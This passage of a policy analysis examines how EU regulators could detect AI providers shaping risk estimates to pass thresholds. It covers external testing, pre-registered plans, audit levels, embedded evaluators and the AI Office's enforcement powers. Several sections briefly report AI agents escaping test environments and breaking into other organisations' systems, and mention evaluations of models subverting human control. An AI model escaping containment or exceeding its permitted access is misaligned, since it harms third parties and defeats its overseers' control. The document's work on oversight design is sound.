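The comparison is only fair if both teams tested the same version of the model with similar effort. An outside team that starts two months later may have better tools, and one that specialises in hacking may be more skilled. Small gaps can also arise by chance. If two teams each try 100 tasks and succeed at 12% and 20%, the difference isn't statistically significant, whereas a difference between 10% and 30% clearly is.

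Rerunning the internal test with the outside team's settings would show how much of the gap comes from differences in testing effort. If the gap closes, the provider tested too weakly, but not necessarily on purpose. Intent would be more likely if, for example, the gaps were large on tests that decide a risk tier and absent on the provider's other tests.

The Code covers this sign better than most. Appendix 3.5 requires evaluation by independent outsiders unless the model is similarly safe to an earlier one or the provider can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search. The Model Report must include any available reports from these evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. After release, providers must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They normally can't delay publication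 of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days.

### Estimates at odds with the provider's own decisions

The interest rates German banks charged suggested that they knew more about their loans' risks than they reported. An AI provider's business decisions may similarly reveal what it really believes about a model's risks.

One possible sign is a mismatch between a provider's security plans and its risk estimate. Measure 6.1 requires each provider to name the attackers it wants to protect its model from, taking the model's capabilities into account, and the Model Report includes this goal. For example, a provider might justify protection against hostile states by arguing that the model would be a serious cyber weapon in their hands, but assume in its risk estimate that the same model hardly helps criminals. Both claims could be true, because states have skills that criminals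 lack. The provider might also protect the model simply because it cost billions to develop.

Insurance is even easier to misinterpret. A provider that buys EUR 500 million of cover against claims from cyber misuse hasn't contradicted its own estimate of EUR 98 million of damage a year, because insurance is for rare, extreme losses and covers only the provider's own liability. It would contradict that estimate if it told the insurer in writing to expect EUR 150 million of damage from the same attacks in the same year. The Code doesn't require providers to submit insurance documents, so the AI Office would have to ask for them.

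One visible sign would be a mismatch between a provider's product claims and its risk model. A company might advertise that its model can test a customer's network without expert help, while its risk model assumes that criminals need an expert for most steps. The advertisement may be exaggerated, but the company may also have internal tests that support it. Unequal testing effort would be stronger evidence. If a provider allows 50 million tokens per task for the coding scores in its launch announcement but only 2 million for its hacking tests, it knew how to get better performance from the model. The Model Report must describe the model's expected uses and how the provider elicited its capabilities, so the AI Office could compare these descriptions with public claims.

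### How strong are the signs?

Any one of these signs would produce many false alarms on its own. Suppose 10% of estimates result from motivated modelling, and a sign appears in 60% of those and in 20% of honest estimates. Among 1,000 estimates, the sign would appear in 60 motivated ones and 180 honest ones, so three-quarters of the flagged estimates would be honest. If estimates were flagged only when a second, independent sign with the same rates was also present, half would be honest. In practice, the signs are not independent, since a change of method can also produce a downward revision and a flat estimate.

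Nobody has yet tested these signs on Model Reports. The ranking below runs from strongest to weakest and is a judgement of how hard it would be to find an innocent explanation for each sign.

| Sign | Basis | Main innocent explanation | Does the AI Office get the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method change turns a failed result into a pass, with no change to the product | Evidence: JPMorgan; experiments with AI analysts | The first method had a real fault | Partly, on request |
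| External scores far above internal ones at similar effort | Evidence: repeat measurements in Gujarat | Better tools or skills | Usually |
| Revisions mostly lower the estimate and stop once it passes | Reasoning | Deliberately pessimistic first draft | Partly, on request |
| Estimate near the bottom of a specification curve with options fixed in advance | Evidence from published research; reasoning for risk estimates | Sound reasons for several low inputs | Only with the full inputs |
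| Estimate conflicts with the provider's own decisions | Evidence: bank interest rates, from a small part of the sample | The decision concerns a different risk | Security and product: mostly; insurance: no |
| Estimate stays flat while capabilities jump | Evidence: banks' trading risk; reasoning for AI | Better safeguards or defences | Mostly |
| Sensitivity analysis tests only favourable changes | Reasoning | Inputs already at the top of their range | Yes, if the provider includes the analysis |
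| Final estimates bunch below the threshold | Evidence from large samples elsewhere; very weak for a few models | Mitigation until the risk is acceptable | Final estimates: yes; first-pass estimates: not routinely |

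## Which audit and review designs could detect it?

Signs such as a late change of method are hard to interpret because outsiders don't know what the provider planned, tried and rejected before it reported. A good review recovers some of this history, or produces a second figure to compare with the first. The designs below expose different choices:

| Design | Scenario choices | Assumptions | Elicitation choices | Access needed |
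|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan lodged before results | If changed later | If changed later | If changed later | A dated plan |
| Common scenarios from the regulator | Yes | Only if inputs are common too | No | None |
| Blind re-estimation | Only if the second team writes its own scenarios | Yes | Only if the second team tests the model | Data and sources, perhaps the model |
| External testing under Appendix 3.5 | No | No | Yes | The model with the fewest safeguards |
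| Company-level audit | At deeper levels | At deeper levels | Yes | Records, staff and models |
| Backtesting | Rarely | For frequent harms | Indirectly | Incident and monitoring data |

### Committing before the results

Before anyone runs a formal test or calculates an estimate, the provider could lodge a dated plan with the AI Office. For the ransomware model, the plan would contain:

- the scenarios, and the rules for choosing them
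- the members of the expert panel, the grounds for excluding an answer, and the method of combining the rest
- the token budget, the number of runs per task and the scoring rule
- the point at which testing and revision stop.

Scientists call this pre-registration. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for outside auditors' protocols, so that auditors can't fit their questions to the results. A plan that covers the provider's whole estimate and is held by a regulator goes further than the paper's proposal.

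The stopping rule needs particular care. For the tests, the team might commit to doubling the token budget until the score has almost stopped rising. For the estimate, it might commit to checking every input once, whether the input looks too high or too low, and then stopping. Following the rule for the estimate prevents the team from continuing to look for mistakes only while the total is EUR 140 million.

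In the earlier example, a provider had a 25% chance of passing with one neutral estimate and a 76% chance if it could pick the lowest of five. Committing to one method brings the chance back to 25%, but only if the provider hasn't already tried the other four in private. That condition is the design's main weakness, because lighter tests during development usually give the team a fair idea of what its model can do before formal testing begins. The provider should therefore submit the plan early and attach any results it already has.

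A plan also doesn't stop a provider from committing at the start to a method that favours it, such as reporting the median instead of the mean. But the AI Office could object before the result is known, when the dispute is easier to settle because neither side knows whether the mean or the median would pass.

Providers should be allowed to depart from the plan if they record each departure and report both the planned and the revised results. A plan written in March may be wrong by May, because a test turns out to be broken or the model solves every task in it. Brundage and colleagues want testers to stay free to explore, since loosely structured attacks on a model often find weaknesses that a fixed protocol misses. Testers can explore alongside the plan, and the provider should have to act on what they find if it reveals a greater risk than the planned tests did.

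A provider that fears leaks could submit only a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the text of its plan. Nobody can recover the plan from the code, but once the provider hands over the plan, the AI Office can confirm that the text is unchanged. Until then, the AI Office can't object to anything in the plan because it hasn't read it.

Alternatively, the AI Office could write a set of scenarios that every provider must use, much as bank supervisors give banks a common test portfolio. The ransomware provider could no longer leave out small companies. The AI Office could also convene one expert panel to estimate the number of groups, their attempts and the average damage for all providers. To pass, the provider would have to cut its estimate of the success rate by 29%, instead of trimming four inputs by just over 8% each. A reviewer is much more likely to notice the large cut. The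 panel would have to give figures for several levels of AI capability, because a more capable model may attract more criminals.

A common list of scenarios will become outdated, and providers could build filters against the specific attacks it lists. The AI Office could revise the list every year, keep some scenarios secret and require providers to add their own. A mistake in a common scenario is harder to protect against, and it would lower every provider's estimate at once.

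### A second estimate made blind

In a blind re-estimation, a second team estimates the same risk without knowing the first team's result. Blinding keeps the second team from staying close to the first team's values. The idea comes from medicine, where the staff who assess patients in a trial often don't know who received the drug.

The provider would first submit its own estimate to the AI Office. The second team would then receive the scenarios, the incident data and the test results, but none of the provider's chosen inputs. It shouldn't know the threshold, since people's estimates may drift towards EUR 100 million if they know that a launch depends on staying below that figure. If the threshold is already public, the organisers could ask each expert for only one input, so that none can work out the total.

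A single comparison proves little. If honest estimates vary as much as in the earlier example, estimates from two honest teams would differ by a factor of up to four in 95% of cases. A gap between EUR 98 million from the provider and EUR 140 million from the second team would therefore not be unusual.

The AI Office can learn more from a pattern across many estimates than from a single one. If a provider's estimates are typically 30% too low, the AI Office would need about 31 pairs of estimates, each with one from the provider and one from a second team, for an 80% chance of detecting the bias. About 16 pairs would be enough if both teams worked from the same data and their errors were therefore correlated at 0.5, but the second team would then repeat any bias in the data that the provider selected.

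The second estimate can be useful even if nobody proves bias, for example if the AI Office asks for a model to pass on both estimates. If the median honest estimate is EUR 140 million, a neutral second estimate would fall below the threshold only 25% of the time, however low the provider's figure is. This rule would also hold back some safer models. If the median honest estimate is EUR 70 million, each estimate has a 24% chance of exceeding the threshold, so about 42% of such models would fail at least one of two independent estimates.

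Blind re-estimation, in which a second team estimates the risk without seeing the provider's estimate, is best at catching assumptions chosen to lower the result. The two teams can compare their inputs line by line afterwards, and if the provider's are lower on all four, it should explain why. A second team that works from the provider's scenarios can't notice if one is missing, and a team that relies on the provider's test results will underestimate the model's capabilities if the provider under-elicited them.

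The main objection to getting a second estimate is that there aren't enough experts. SaferAI could recruit only nine for its ransomware study. Language models could produce a second estimate in minutes, but in that study they estimated a far smaller effect from AI than the human experts did. It is more practical to re-estimate only the two or three inputs that affect the total most, for a few risks that the AI Office picks at random. The Office shouldn't pick only estimates close to the threshold, because providers will then submit slightly lower ones to avoid review.

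### Outside tests under Appendix 3.5

Appendix 3.5 of the Code already requires independent evaluators to test the model for each systemic risk, with adequate access, time and computing power. The evaluators need expertise in the risk and sound information security. The provider may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of their tests without permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass those tests.

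These tests directly target elicitation choices. If a provider stops at 10 million tokens and reports a success rate of 17.5%, outside evaluators who continue to 50 million might find 30%. The comparison is most informative if the provider fixes its result before it hears from the evaluators, but Appendix 3.5 doesn't require that order. The evaluators also can't correct the estimate's other inputs.

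The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models creates a loophole because a provider shows that a new model is similar to an older reference model partly by running lightweight benchmarks itself. A provider that under-elicits the new model on these benchmarks can avoid the outside tests that would have exposed the under-elicitation. The Code limits this by requiring benchmarks that are at least state of the art, a margin for measurement error and a justification in the Model Report. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another one or complete the steps it skipped.

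The other exemption applies if a provider can't find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for instance through a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The provider must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, though the Code doesn't specify how much to allow. The ransomware provider might widen its safety margin from 20% to 30%, which would lower its working limit from EUR 80 million to EUR 70 million. A provider could make its search fail by offering little money, setting an impossible deadline or strictly limiting publication. It has to justify the exemption in the Model Report, and the AI Office could ask for the terms of the call and the replies.

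The Model Report must include test results and methods, along with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so readers can examine the tests themselves. In a hacking test, a sample could be the full record of one run. A reader might see that a file was missing or that the run hit its token limit while the model was still making progress.

Five samples are enough to reveal only common faults. If a software fault spoiled 10% of the runs, the chance that five random samples include at least one spoiled run is:

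1 − 0.9^5 = 0.41, or 41%

If a fault affected 10% of the runs, officials would need 29 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one affected run. If it affected 40%, five samples would give them a 92% chance. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and probably should whenever a risk tier depends on a test. The provider draws the samples, so officials would do better to pick the run numbers themselves from a complete list.

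Providers can reasonably object to giving outsiders a model without safeguards, because a thief who stole that access could use it for real attacks. But evaluators can work on the provider's premises or through a secured connection. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial in which Anthropic and AISI used secure hardware to protect both the model and the tests. The trial covered only small systems not in commercial use, so the method still has to be proven on a frontier model.

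Timing is a separate limitation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version, shortly before release, come too late for risks that arise during development. Apollo, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, cites the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A test of the finished model could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier.

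### Four levels of company audit

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the company as a whole, because an audit can be right about one model and still give a false picture of the risk. Auditors might test the public version while staff use a more dangerous one internally. The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how far auditors rely on the company's word:

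| Level | Duration and rough cost | What auditors can find | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; USD 300,000 to 600,000 | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Capabilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months; USD 1 million or more | Carelessness; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
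| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment and corner-cutting; material misstatements | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including quite small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the costs are loose guesses. In January 2026 they thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately and AAL-2 by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if heavy investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

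An AAL-1 audit would rarely expose a shaped estimate, because the auditors accept most of the company's statements without checking them. At AAL-2, they repeat a sample of the company's tests, read its decision records and interview staff from several departments. If the ransomware team had tested its model with three token budgets and reported only the lowest score, AAL-2 auditors would have a fair chance of finding out.

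Choices about assumptions are harder to catch. Brundage and colleagues distinguish errors, which lower assurance levels can detect, from intentional deception, which generally takes a higher level. Motivated modelling falls between the two, because there may be no false document to find and staff may sincerely believe the reasons they give. The best evidence would be the team's first estimate and the messages staff exchanged while revising it. Auditors get continuous access to internal safety communications only at AAL-3, but an AAL-2 auditor could get evidence nearly as good by asking for every dated version of a single spreadsheet.

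The Code doesn't require such audits. Measure 8.1 calls for internal assurance, supported by outside assurance "as appropriate", so a provider can argue that its own audit department is enough.

Companies worry that auditors with broad access could leak trade secrets or help someone steal the model's weights. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already let potential buyers inspect their books under strict controls. Auditors of AI companies could likewise work on company devices, with only a few auditors allowed to see the most sensitive material. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they propose that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. Otherwise, a provider could protect a weak estimate by declaring the spreadsheet behind it confidential.

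### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September. Both pledges would give evaluators more access than most earlier outside testers had.

A team from METR has since started work at Anthropic, the company announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the six METR staff have roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data or privileged exchanges with lawyers, and they need special approval to see details of model architecture. METR may publish its findings on the level of risk, and Anthropic has no veto.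 The company can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, but METR may say publicly if it considers them excessive.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They will concentrate on alignment (whether models act as their developers intend) and on safeguards during training and internal use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months on whether models try to subvert human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

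METR's team at Anthropic is probably best placed to catch motivated modelling, because it works beside the people who make the risk assessments and may publish its own view of the risk. Transluce could find weak elicitation, but only in alignment tests. The stated subjects of the four assessments at OpenAI don't include estimates of criminal misuse, so a figure like the ransomware provider's could go unexamined.

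The terms for talking to staff also matter. Under Apollo's conditions, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may also disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it falls short of Altman's pledge.

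Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, made a similar criticism in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list. The lack of chat access is a serious gap for detecting motivated modelling, because a manager's question about whether the team could "get this under 100" would be in a chat message and not in the spreadsheet.

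Employees also have to feel safe talking to assessors. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC article republished by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who fear the same outcome will volunteer less information to assessors.

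Security specialist Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He is surely right about auditing the whole company, but Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a smaller job, in which evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims. Six people could well reconstruct how one estimate went from EUR 140 million to EUR 98 million.

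METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's written risk arguments. In May, METR (2026) published an original and an updated version of its review of a section on automated research, with an appendix on the differences. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also lists material it drew on from an earlier review: five passages missing from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Reviewers could use internal drafts to see how a provider's reasoning changed. METR published two more reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in October and November.

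### Checking estimates against incidents

Backtesting can't confirm that a catastrophe is as unlikely as a provider claims, but an event that does happen is evidence that the provider's estimate was too low. Suppose a provider puts the chance of a serious loss-of-control incident at 1% a year, a critic puts it at 20%, and one occurs within the year. The incident was 20 times as likely on the critic's estimate as on the provider's. One such event doesn't prove that the provider understated the risk, since a provider that makes a hundred honest 1% estimates should expect about one of the events to happen.

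For frequent harms, even with perfect records, it takes time to detect an estimate that is too low. The ransomware provider predicts 14 successful attacks a year, based on 200 attempts and a 7% success rate. If the true rate is 10%, there will be 20 on average. At the usual 5% significance level, a test on one year's count would detect the difference only 44% of the time. Three years of counts would raise that to about 80%, but by then the provider would probably have replaced the model.

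Real records are incomplete, so they work better for rejecting a low estimate than for confirming one. If a provider assumes 200 ransomware attempts a year but its monitoring catches 90 in three months, the assumption is almost certainly too low, because undetected attempts can only add to the total. If the monitoring catches only 10, the assumption may be right or the monitoring may be missing many attempts.

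Near misses, which the Code defines as situations in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't, provide more data. For example, a criminal might get past the model's filters and obtain a working attack program, but the victim's security software blocks it. Cases like this test one assumption at a time, such as the share of attackers that the filters stop. Under Measure 7.6, a provider may have to update its Model Report because of near misses, and Measure 9.2 requires serious-incident reports to cover any related patterns, which may include near misses.

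Some predictions can be checked sooner. The Model Report must list foreseeable conditions under which the provider's reasons for release would no longer hold. Later evidence could show that a condition such as "more than 60 groups use the model for ransomware" has been met, but "a material change in the threat landscape" is too vague to test. The AI Office could also ask the provider to predict outside evaluators' scores before the evaluation starts.

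Backtesting seldom shows which choice made an estimate too low. It also depends on the provider's own count of near misses, and a provider that expects to be punished for a high count will search less thoroughly. Requiring a wider safety margin, which is milder than punishment, might avoid this, and under the Code the margin should already reflect past accuracy. If a provider's past estimates proved 30% too low, its working limit for the next model should fall from EUR 100 million to EUR 70 million, before any other allowance. A provider would then gain nothing in the long run from lowering each estimate by 30%, and nobody would have to prove that it did so deliberately.

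### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

All the designs that use outsiders depend on whether those outsiders are free to disagree with the provider. The Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider. It doesn't limit the evaluator's fees, and the provider chooses the evaluator, though it must explain that choice in the Model Report based on the evaluator's qualifications.

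Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture shows why the definition may not be enough. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. Accenture is too large to depend much on Anthropic's fees, but it has a commercial reason to keep the relationship friendly. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

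Brundage and colleagues think payment should never depend on an audit's findings, but they don't think that is enough, because an auditor may still hope for more work or continued access. They note that other professions treat a client as a threat to independence once it pays 10% or 15% of an auditor's yearly fees. An auditor that worked only for frontier AI companies would need more than ten equally large clients to stay below 10%. The Code's drafters expected only 5 to 15 such providers, so the limit would have to be higher or auditors would need other work.

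Non-profits that raise their own money avoid the fee problem. METR reported in August that it had raised about USD 71 million in commitments in six months. But a company can still end an evaluator's access, and an evaluator without access to a leading company loses much of its purpose. Contracts that guarantee access for a fixed period, whatever the evaluator publishes, would help.

The AI Office could instead assign evaluators at random and pay them a fixed fee from a fund that all providers finance, as researchers did with factory auditors in Gujarat. Random assignment needs a pool of qualified teams for each risk, and for biological weapons there may be only a few. Some of them will have worked for the provider or hold its shares. Brundage and colleagues would bar people with direct shareholdings from leading an audit, but let them contribute to a narrow technical part if they disclose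 the conflict. They also propose a body that inspects the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, similar to the one the United States created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal. This body could repeat a random sample of audits, so that an auditor who overlooked a convenient assumption would risk losing accreditation.

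## What can the AI Office do with an estimate it distrusts?

Suppose the ransomware provider's Model Report gives an estimate of EUR 98 million, just under the threshold of EUR 100 million, and an official at the AI Office doubts the 7% success rate behind it. The model may already be on sale, because the provider didn't need the Office's approval to release it. The AI Act gives the European Commission, which acts through the AI Office, these ways to respond:

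| Article | Power | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | Act on an alert from the scientific panel | The panel suspects a concrete risk at EU level |
| 91 | Request documents and information | The Office needs them to assess compliance |
| 92 | Evaluate the model itself | The information is insufficient, or the Office is investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | Request mitigations, restrictions, withdrawal or recall | For mitigations, an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern |
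| 101 | Fine the provider | The provider acted intentionally or negligently |

### From an alert to a fine

The scientific panel has 60 independent experts. According to the European Commission, their main tasks include alerting the AI Office to systemic risks. Miles Brundage and Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the audit proposal and the study of risk thresholds discussed earlier, are both members. An alert must include facts and reasons. A panel member who hasn't seen the provider's calculation could hardly write one about a 7% success rate, so alerts are better suited to dangerous capabilities that show up in public tests. The Office can also act without an alert.

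The AI Office's natural first step is a request under Article 91, which could cover the full calculation, the studies the provider's team considered and the records of its test runs. If the answers aren't enough, the Office can test the model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedural rules, allows the Commission to request every level of access that the provider's own employees have, including access to the model's weights. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging of these tests, so that the provider can't see what officials tried.

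With that access, evaluators could rerun the hacking tests with 50 million tokens instead of 10 million and see whether the score rises. Like the outside tests under Appendix 3.5, this would check elicitation but few of the other inputs to the risk estimate.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do this work. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with the provider or any other provider in at least the previous 12 months. This could count against METR and Apollo Research, which have teams inside Anthropic and OpenAI, though the rule doesn't exclude them outright.

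If the evaluation raises serious concern, the Commission can request mitigations under Article 93. The provider may also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. The ransomware provider, for example, might offer to check the identity of users of its model's hacking functions. That would reduce the risk even if nobody settled whether the correct success rate was 7% or 10%. In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, but only if there is a risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding that the provider broke the law. A dispute over one input is unlikely to meet that test.

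Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It must impose the fine within five years of the conduct in question, but each investigative step, such as an information request, restarts that period, normally up to ten years in total. Signatories must keep descriptions of their tests for at least ten years, so the evidence should still exist.

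The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher, so a provider with a turnover of EUR 20 billion could be fined up to EUR 600 million. Suppose a low estimate saves this provider from a delay that would have cost it EUR 100 million. By the reasoning Colliard applied to banks, the maximum fine deters the provider only if it expects more than a 17% chance of having to pay. If it expects a fine of EUR 150 million instead, the chance has to exceed 67%. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) quotes Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, who expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine.

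### How the Office has used its powers

The Office has had these powers since 2 August 2026. It sent its first information requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, although Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. One set of requests concerned security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, and the other concerned copyright and training data. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that the first set went to about ten companies with the most advanced models.

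Providers probably have to answer the requests, even though Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act, companies don't have to answer simple requests about AI systems (products built on models). But Mondaq calls these requests legally binding and mentions no such exception in Article 91, which covers the models themselves. Article 101 provides for a fine if a provider fails to comply.

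The Office then turned to the summer's incidents, in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the Office found the documents insufficient. The Office then sent questions, to which its scientific panel contributed, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Among other things, the Office asked what the companies had changed in their risk assessments as a result of the incidents. This is the closest the Office is publicly known to have come to questioning a risk estimate.

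In early December, the AI Office had only made requests. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that unnamed sources expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

The companies may dispute whether the Act applies. It exempts research, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers models still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. This argument would be weaker for the ransomware provider, because its model is on sale and its Model Report relies on the tests it ran beforehand.

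### Which failure could the Office prove?

The Office would struggle to prove that the provider chose 7% in order to pass, because the figure is based on a real study. If the Office had to prove motive, it would lose most cases of motivated modelling.

The AI Office doesn't have to prove that a provider lowered an estimate on purpose, because *Article 101* of the AI Act allows a fine when a provider "intentionally or negligently" breaks the Act's rules. The Office still has to identify a rule that the provider broke, and a low estimate doesn't break one merely because another expert would have estimated a higher risk.

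One possible charge is that the provider supplied "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", which Article 101 lists separately. "Incomplete" and "misleading" matter here, because a Model Report in which every sentence is true could still be either. But the phrase comes directly after the words about formal requests, and it isn't clear whether it also covers a report that a provider submits under the Code without such a request. The Office can avoid the problem by formally requesting the report, and by asking about the history that the report leaves out:

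- Which estimates of this risk did your team calculate before the final one, and on what dates?
- Which scenarios, studies and expert answers did it consider and leave out?
- Which token budgets did it try, and what was the score with each?

If the provider answers truthfully, the Office learns about the first estimate of EUR 140 million. If the provider leaves that estimate out, the Office can prove with one dated spreadsheet that the answer was incomplete, which is much easier than proving a motive. The questions should ask for facts, because in competition cases the EU's Court of Justice has let the Commission demand facts and documents but not an admission of guilt, and it may well apply the same limit here. Under the procedural rules, the Commission can also reopen a case it closed on the basis of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, which gives the provider another reason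 to answer fully.

The Office could instead attack the method. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and the Code fills in the details. How well this works depends on what the provider did:

| What the provider did | Could the Office call the method inadequate? |
|---|---|
| Stopped its hacking tests at 10 million tokens while the score was still rising | Probably: AISI has published tests with 50 million |
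| Left attacks on infrastructure out of its cyber scenarios | Probably: the Code names them |
| Chose the lower of two reasonable studies | Hardly, on its own |
| Chose the low value for all four inputs without giving a reason | Perhaps: the pattern needs an explanation |
| Kept a safety margin of 2% | Probably: honest estimates vary far more than that |

The last row may be the best option in the ransomware case. The Office could accept EUR 98 million as a defensible estimate and still argue that a provider this uncertain about its inputs needs a wider margin. The provider would then have to explain why a 2% margin is enough.

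Elsewhere, the Office has a weaker case that a provider's method was inadequate, because the field has few settled standards. For example, there is no accepted way to estimate how many criminal groups will use a model, so the Office can hardly fault a provider for not following one. Words such as "appropriate" let the Office object to a poor method that nobody foresaw, but they also let a provider reply that the Code left the choice to it. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, and it may hesitate to punish a company for breaking an unwritten standard. Virkkunen said that the Office sent companies guidance on external evaluations along with its requests. Similar written guidance on risk modelling would make later cases easier to prove.

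A breach of the Code is evidence that the provider didn't meet its duties under Article 55 of the Act. It isn't in itself grounds for a fine, because the Code is voluntary and the fines in Article 101 are for violations of the Act.

### Records, whistleblowers and risk culture

Measure 10.1 requires a signatory to record its key decisions and, when it relies on a particular method to show that it follows the Code, why it chose that method. The ransomware provider should therefore be able to explain why it preferred one study to another. A missing explanation supports a charge of negligence, though it doesn't prove bias. Since the provider may wait until the Office asks before compiling these records, officials should also request the original files with their dates.

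The Office's powers over models mostly let it make requests. Mondaq describes a power to inspect premises and interview people, but only for AI systems that the Office supervises. To find out whether a manager asked the team to get the figure under 100, an official may have to rely on the company to hand over any message that shows this.

An employee could also send the AI Office evidence about a risk estimate through its whistleblower tool, which is open to people with a professional connection to a provider, such as engineers, contractors and compliance staff. According to Help Net Security, they can stay anonymous and still answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. A tip can let the Office make a more precise request, such as "Please send the version of the cyber spreadsheet saved on 12 March." The Office still needs to check the tip, because an employee who saw the estimate fall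 from EUR 140 million to EUR 98 million may not know that a colleague had found a real mistake.

Anonymity gives whistleblowers limited protection, because if only five people knew about the first estimate, the company has few people to suspect. Many of the staff who assess risk work in the United States, where EU rules against retaliation are of little practical help. Under Measure 8.3 of the Code, one sign of a healthy risk culture is that a company doesn't retaliate against workers who take concerns about systemic risk to the authorities.

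Measure 8.3 also lists incentives and independence that encourage unbiased assessment, as signs of good culture rather than fixed requirements. The Office can examine these without settling any technical dispute. It could ask whether the risk team's bonuses depend on the launch date, who can overrule the team, and what anonymous staff surveys found. A bonus for launching on time doesn't prove that an estimate is too low. But a company that knew its staff gained from low estimates, and had nobody check those estimates, would find it harder to deny negligence.

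### Providers that haven't signed

Article 55 applies to every provider of a model with systemic risk, including companies such as Meta that declined to sign the Code. A company that hasn't signed must show that it complies by other adequate means. It doesn't have to write a Framework, set acceptance criteria or produce a Model Report in the form the Code prescribes, so the Office may have no threshold or estimate to question. The Office would then have to ask the company how it assessed the risk and judge the answer against the Act's much shorter text.

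Not signing gives Meta more freedom but less certainty. A signatory can argue that it did what a measure in the Code required, whereas Meta would have to persuade the Office that its own approach is good enough. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, non-signatories may also receive more requests for information and access. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take account of commitments made under a code of practice. This presumably helps signatories that kept their commitments, though the legal text doesn't say so.

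### Can the Office keep up?

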